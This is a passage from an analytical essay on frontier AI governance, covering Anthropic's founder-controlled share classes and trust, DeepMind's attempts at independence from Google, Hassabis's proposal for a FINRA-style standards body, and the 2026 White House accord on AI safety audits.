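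The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. They would not cover the danger illustrated by the East India Company. A lab could pass every test and still become so rich, or so necessary to the government, that nobody could refuse it anything. Amodei may have limited the tests deliberately, because a regulator with broad powers over AI companies could abuse those powers. He did ask for safeguards against political favouritism. That leaves a lab's internal structure to deal with its power. He offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example and called on the industry to explore "mechanisms that go further".

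In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's earlier essays contain a partial answer. The California and New York transparency laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's June proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power.

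Those exemptions protect small companies from the cost of compliance. They do not fully answer Sacks, because a company that grows large enough to challenge the leaders would face the same rules with less money and experience. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would bind whichever lab was ahead. But it would also spare Anthropic from slowing down while its rivals carried on, and Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

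### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, had described who would control the company. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only classes A and N give their holders a financial stake.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
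|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

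The founders' single share therefore carries more votes than all the others combined on any matter put to shareholders generally. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers of class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The company's leaders had not held extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

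The main exception is the board, where the trust picks four of the seven members. The founders and the public elect the other three, who are Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and a third director the company had not yet named in September, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Since the founders have 50.1% of that vote, they can fill all three seats. Before the listing, outside investors with preferred shares chose one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust kept its four seats, so the influence the founders gained over the board came from those investors.

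The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. It also isn't especially distant from management. Amodei thanked Shah and Fontaine for commenting on drafts of his June essay. Friendly relations between a board and a chief executive are normal, but they make it hard to predict what the trustees would do in a serious dispute.

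If the trustees decided that Amodei was releasing models recklessly, the four directors they choose could dismiss him as chief executive, because those directors form a majority of the board. He would keep his board seat, because the founders' share determines who fills it. The founders might also be able to challenge his dismissal. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and presumed that any such mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The employees' class E shares would serve as tie-breakers on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's staff may therefore be able to support their chief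 executive by voting, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's staff had to do to bring Altman back.

A majority of the seven founders directs the founders' share, so Amodei and his sister would need two more founders to agree with them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Those terms make Anthropic less dependent on one person than Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone holds most of the votes. But if only three founders were left, any two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote.

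### Giving away wealth and keeping votes

Dina reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (2026) that Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, each founder has about 240 million class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. After they donate 80% of their shares, they will together own around 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the controlling share votes.

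In January Amodei had described how extreme wealth turns into political power. Anthropic's structure separates the two, but in a way that lets the founders give up their wealth and keep their power. The company likewise gave up little power when it put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund, because all of those shares are class N, which carries almost no votes.

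Amodei wrote about giving away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic's founders have made a serious commitment to give away their wealth, but a limited one to give away their power. They let people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, which few founders of large companies have done. Then, just before the public could buy shares, they acquired a controlling vote over most other matters.

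The argument for founder control is that it protects Anthropic's mission from investors. Altman made a similar argument in 2023 for keeping OpenAI private. With enough votes, shareholders could replace directors who put safety ahead of profit, or support a takeover. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might make decisions that hurt its financial performance, and described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Jerusalem Post. The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. The structure also limits the influence of other technology giants. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the listing, Zinner reported. If its shares carried ordinary votes, Google, which owns another leading lab, would have a say in running Anthropic.

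This case is strongest when investors want the company to take more risks, but sometimes they want it to take fewer. Founder control let Meta's management spend years resisting shareholder activists who were arguably right to raise concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) grants that the arrangement could protect long-term research, but objects that a small group's judgements about safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years.

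Anthropic could also have protected its mission from investors by giving the controlling 50.1% share of the vote to the trust instead of the founders, much as OpenAI's restructuring gave its special stock to a foundation. The best argument for choosing the founders is that OpenAI's directors could not make Altman's dismissal last. Anthropic's founders know the technology better than the trustees do and probably have more of the staff's loyalty, which would make them harder for outsiders to push aside, but also harder to stop if they were the ones making the mistake.

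## Hassabis's calls for international governance

Altman and Amodei helped design the structures that govern their companies, but Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and cannot set its ownership or voting rules. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own super-voting shares that give them just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Since August 2026, Hassabis has not run the AI division day to day. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). An engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Google disputed that power was shifting from London to California.

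Hassabis mostly talks about the race to build AGI and the institutions the world lacks. In a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs. He seldom mentions Google's power, although OpenAI's founders feared in 2017 that he might create an AGI dictatorship. He has said little in public about whether a company should control AGI. He came close in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he wrote that the economic and philosophical questions AGI raises "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". His view of corporate control is clearer from DeepMind's private negotiations with Google.

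### DeepMind's bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they wanted a ban on Google using their technology for military purposes and an ethics board to oversee the technology. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hodson in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, revealed that a contract between the two companies, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind developed, "whenever it may be created" (quoted in 9to5Google). Google never published the board's membership, but a source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on it.

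The agreement went further than OpenAI's Charter because it would have taken control of AGI away from DeepMind's owner. But DeepMind would have had to enforce the contract against the company that owned and funded it. The agreement also gave the public no say, and would have moved control from a large company to a small group whose members outsiders could not name.

In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They reasoned that a single company should not control such powerful AI, an argument that Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) also reported. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a review board made up mostly of Google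 executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google covered DeepMind's large losses and supplied its computing power. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the research.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave him more staff and computing power, but also made him responsible for Google's most important products. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He deserves credit for having tried to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, but he stayed at the company after the attempt failed.

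### Three models for a world body

Hassabis has also proposed international institutions, which might be able to limit Google even if a contract with the company could not. In an October 2023 interview with *The Guardian*, he suggested starting with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, followed by an international centre for AI safety research and perhaps eventually a body to audit AI projects. By early 2025 he was describing a more ambitious research centre, where countries would work together on the last steps to AGI.

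| Model | What it does now | What an AI version would do | What the labs would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Runs research that its member states fund jointly | Carry out the final steps to AGI | Control of their most valuable work |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons | Look for unsafe AI projects | Secrecy, and some freedom if governments act on the findings |
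| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research for governments | Assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is | Nothing directly, because it would only advise |

The CERN model would take the most power from companies, but only if the joint project replaced their own projects. Google would then have to hand over researchers, chips and plans it has spent many billions of dollars on. The safety centre that Hassabis described in 2023 would have required Google to give up far less, because the labs could have used its findings and kept competing. A joint AGI project would also put a great deal of power in one place. It might stop any company from getting far ahead, but people outside the member countries would still need a way to check the governments in charge.

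An inspectorate would let the labs keep developing AI. Its strength would depend on what happened after it found a violation. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

Governments have made the most progress on the advisory model. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a separate international report on AI safety, but neither has any authority over AI labs.

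At the SXSW London festival in June 2025, Hassabis said that international cooperation was essential because AI crosses borders, but looked difficult given the state of geopolitics. He hoped the need for cooperation would become clearer as AI improved.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought he would. His answer implied that competition was pushing him to go faster than he thought wise. But it committed him to very little, because no lab can make all its rivals stop, and one that waits for universal agreement can keep going indefinitely.

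Hassabis could not have promised a pause on Google's behalf. He gave up his operational role in August, when Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slowdown a month later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### The July 2026 proposal

In his July essay Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, broker-funded organisation that supervises brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would pay most of the new body's costs, so that it could hire good engineers and afford enough computing power for large-scale tests.

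The essay gives seats on the board to independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority. That majority matters a great deal when the companies being tested are paying for the tests, and the commitment to it would be more secure if the essay included it.

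The system would work as follows:

1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide which scores made a model "Frontier-class". It would raise the thresholds as AI improved, and weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
2. Labs would voluntarily share frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards.
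3. The labs would help to design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that labs could not train their models to pass.
4. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before a company could deploy it in the US market.

The rules could cover open and closed models from any country. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough.

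The voluntary stage would change fairly little. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that a US executive order had already created a voluntary 30-day review in June, with no power to block a launch. "Up to 30 days" also sets only a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over a model the day before release. The mandatory stage would take a real decision away from the labs, but Hassabis gives no date for it and does not say who would judge whether the tests were ready.

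Hassabis also does not explain who could order the slowdown or what would happen to a lab that refused. Even so, a body under federal supervision might give competing labs a lawful way to hold back products together. If they agreed to do so privately, they would risk breaking antitrust law.

Like the tests Amodei proposed, Hassabis's would measure only what a model can do, not how much power its maker has gained. Amodei discusses that power elsewhere, but Hassabis's essay doesn't mention it.

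### From a world body to an American one

Hassabis called his plan a "US-initiated effort" that could lead to shared international standards. Kellerman, in *AI*, inferred that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all. Timing was probably another reason to start with one country, since Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year, and a treaty would take longer.

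Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, called the plan "politically astute" because the Trump administration opposed a licensing regime but might accept an industry-funded body that began with voluntary tests. Even Sacks saw merit in it. The labs also had reasons to want clear rules. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and with no established procedure to follow, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

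By then Altman was the one asking for a US-led international forum to serve as an atomic energy agency for AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

An American body would have trouble regulating Chinese labs. The main incentive Hassabis offers is access to the US market, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to US approval. China has called for a global organisation open to every country. Chinese labs also release many of their best models openly, and people can download them from servers abroad even if they haven't passed an American test. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the top American models.

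Market access would still have some effect. Kahn compared the proposal to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose drug decisions regulators in many other countries rely on. But a government building AI for its own army or intelligence services would not need American customers, and might make the most dangerous systems.

### Whether the labs can police themselves

Self-regulation can bind companies when the law backs it. American brokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Hassabis's proposed body would have no such power over the labs until testing became compulsory. Until then, a lab that disliked a result could release its model anyway.

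FINRA's own record is also mixed, and Kahn reports two criticisms of it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" and found that FINRA had labelled no firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. Kahn also quotes Bengio, who understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, with independent audits.

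Smaller competitors object instead to who is writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepted the need for rules but accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Two days later, in September, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly answers the objection, but a company that caught up with the leading labs would face tests those labs had helped design.

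Two weeks before Hassabis's essay, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responded to a similar offer that AI companies had made at the June G7 summit. It urged governments to accept the offer, provided that they and civil society joined the process and could enforce the resulting standards.

### The White House accord

The government and the companies next adopted an agreement weaker than Hassabis's plan. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page text sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluation and a compliance check by independent directors. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies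 as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

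Hassabis wanted one body to test every frontier model and eventually to keep models that failed off the market. Under the accord, each company instead hires its own auditor. Public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires those audits, and since the Enron scandal a federal board has inspected the auditors. The board committees are a weak check on Google in particular, because Page and Brin have enough votes to decide who sits on Alphabet's board.

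Google's record gives some reason to doubt its voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it promised to be open about how it tested its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promise, which it denied.

There is still a reasonable case for the accord as a first step. The companies could begin without waiting for Congress, and lawmakers will find it easier to require audits once there are auditors who know how to do them. A legal requirement has followed a voluntary commitment before. In Seoul the labs also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers the following year.

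The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not commit anyone to passing them. The people involved already disagree about whether more should follow. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.
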